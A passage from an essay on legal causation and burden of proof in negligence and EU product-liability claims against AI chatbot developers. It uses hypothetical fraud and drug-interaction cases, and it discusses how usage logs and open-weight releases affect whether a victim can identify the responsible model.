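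*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) goes further. A Navy hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The drug might have caused the disease even at the normal dose, so her side had to show that she would not have developed it without the overdose. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant can then offer evidence that it did not.

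This reasoning could reverse the verdict in the table's third row. Leaving out a fraud filter is careless because it makes frauds like this one more likely, and such a fraud happened. The printing company could therefore win unless the developer produced evidence about where users go after being refused. That seems fair in one respect, since the developer is better placed to study its own users. The developer's best reply is that nearly every careless act raises the risk of some accident, so the rule could make developers pay for many losses that a filter would not have prevented.

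Ramakrishnan considers Calabresi's version especially friendly to plaintiffs but finds a milder form of it throughout negligence law. Juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so a judge who sees strong evidence of carelessness can let a weak case on causation go to the jury. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to attempt a rescue after learning that a crewman was missing. The man had last been seen more than five hours earlier and may already have been dead, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. The court in *Grimstad* had not been as lenient with the drowned barge captain's family.

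Some courts go beyond leniency and make the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the legally required warning sign, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on the motel, partly because the motel's failure to provide a lifeguard had left the family without a witness. A developer that carelessly kept no records of how criminals used its model might face a similar argument.

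Section 28 of the Restatement states the general rule and one formal exception. In the final draft of the text, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005), the plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the harm. The burden moves to the defendants if four conditions hold:

- The plaintiff sues everyone who might be responsible.
- Each of them acted wrongfully and exposed the plaintiff to a risk.
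- The wrongful conduct of at least one of them caused the harm.
- The plaintiff can't reasonably be expected to prove whose conduct it was.

The model for this exception is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. Sanders (2009), in *The Controversial Comment C*, calls the exception hardly controversial. The exception would help the printing company if the email could have come from either of two chatbots whose developers had both carelessly left out filters. If the company sued both developers, each would have to prove that its own model did not produce the email. The exception wouldn't apply if an innocent website could also have supplied the email.

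The exception addresses only whose model it was, so the company would still have to show that at least one developer's lapse caused its loss. Each developer could argue that, with its own filter in place, the fraudster would have used the other model. If a court assumed both lapses had been corrected, the fraudster would be left with web search and the minimum would be 75%. The phrase "one or more of them" in section 28 allows that reading, but a court could also insist on examining each lapse separately.

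### The European presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) contains presumptions of this kind and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Products on the market by December 9, 2026, remain under the 1985 rules, but an older chatbot can come under the new rules if a later update substantially changes it.

An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 makes two exceptions for the causal link. A court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are at least likely but technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claim that would require explaining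 the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the woman with the cold remedy lives in France and shows that the chatbot was defective because it did not check a published list of dangerous drug combinations. Her illness is the kind that such a defect typically causes, so the court would presume that the defect caused it. The company would then have to prove that she would have fallen ill even with a chatbot that checked the list. The baseline is still a chatbot without the defect, but the company now loses on causation if nobody can show what would have happened with that chatbot.

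The directive would not help the printing company, because it excludes businesses' losses and purely financial harm. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data that they don't use professionally.

### Usage logs and open-weight models

When a model runs on its developer's computers, the usage log can show that the fraudster asked for the email, that no filter intervened and that he copied the answer a minute later. The log can also help the defense, for example if he mentioned that he already had a good draft from elsewhere. European courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

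The developer of an open-weight model has no such log, and the printing company might have only the email, which several models could have written. Unless the police seize the fraudster's computer, the company may never learn which model he used, and statistics about success rates can't help it until it knows whom to sue.

The perverse incentive that Ramakrishnan describes could be large. Suppose a hosted model causes 100 frauds of $50,000 each, and 80% of the victims can prove which model was responsible. The developer pays $4 million. If the same model with open weights causes three times as many frauds, but only 10% of the 300 victims can identify it, the developer pays $1.5 million, less than half as much.

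Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law limits this incentive better than strict liability does. Under negligence, a developer that chooses the riskier form of release without a good reason is more likely to be found careless, which partly offsets the advantage of being hard to identify. Under strict liability, carelessness is irrelevant, so nothing offsets that advantage. But the offset under negligence applies only when the victim can identify the model, because otherwise the developer will not have to defend its choice in court.

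The European directive doesn't close this gap either. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that releases open weights as part of its business may still be liable, but it only has to disclose evidence it has, and it has no logs of what happened on other people's computers.
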